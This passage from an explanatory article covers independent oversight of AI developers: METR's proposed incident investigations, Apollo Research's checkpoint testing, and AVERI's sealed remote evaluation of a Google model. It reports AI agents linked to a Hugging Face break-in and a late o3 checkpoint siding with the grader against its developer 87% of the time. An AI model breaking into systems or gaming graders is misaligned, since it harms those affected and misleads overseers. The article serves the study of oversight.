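METR has argued for independent investigations after serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would establish which safeguards were active, whether training had rewarded the misbehavior, and whether the developer's planned repairs would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests quicker, narrower inquiries to establish the basic facts. Investigations use scarce experts where something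 has definitely gone wrong, but they can't start until the harm has happened and someone has noticed it. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it.

Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehavior, wants outsiders to examine how a model changes during training. As MINT Research describes the proposal, evaluators would test copies of the model saved during training, look at the training data, and review how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo has already tested saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model. In one scenario, a late copy sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier copy. Apollo has a stake in the proposal because it hopes to do such assessments itself, but the reasoning is sound. An evaluator can study saved copies months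 after a change happened, and the developer could run the tests for her.

Remote testing can also protect both sides' secrets. In the summer of 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage heads, tested a Google model inside a sealed section of Google's computers. Google could not see the questions, and AVERI could not see the model's inner workings. According to the technical report on the test, the extra computing cost was under 5%, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

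The test used a small model that fitted on a single chip, AVERI could not inspect all of the code, and it had to rely partly on Google's own services to verify that the sealed section was secure. Even without these limits, an evaluator could use the method only to answer questions about a model, not to find out what a team had noticed in May or why the staff on call in June thought the test could safely go on.
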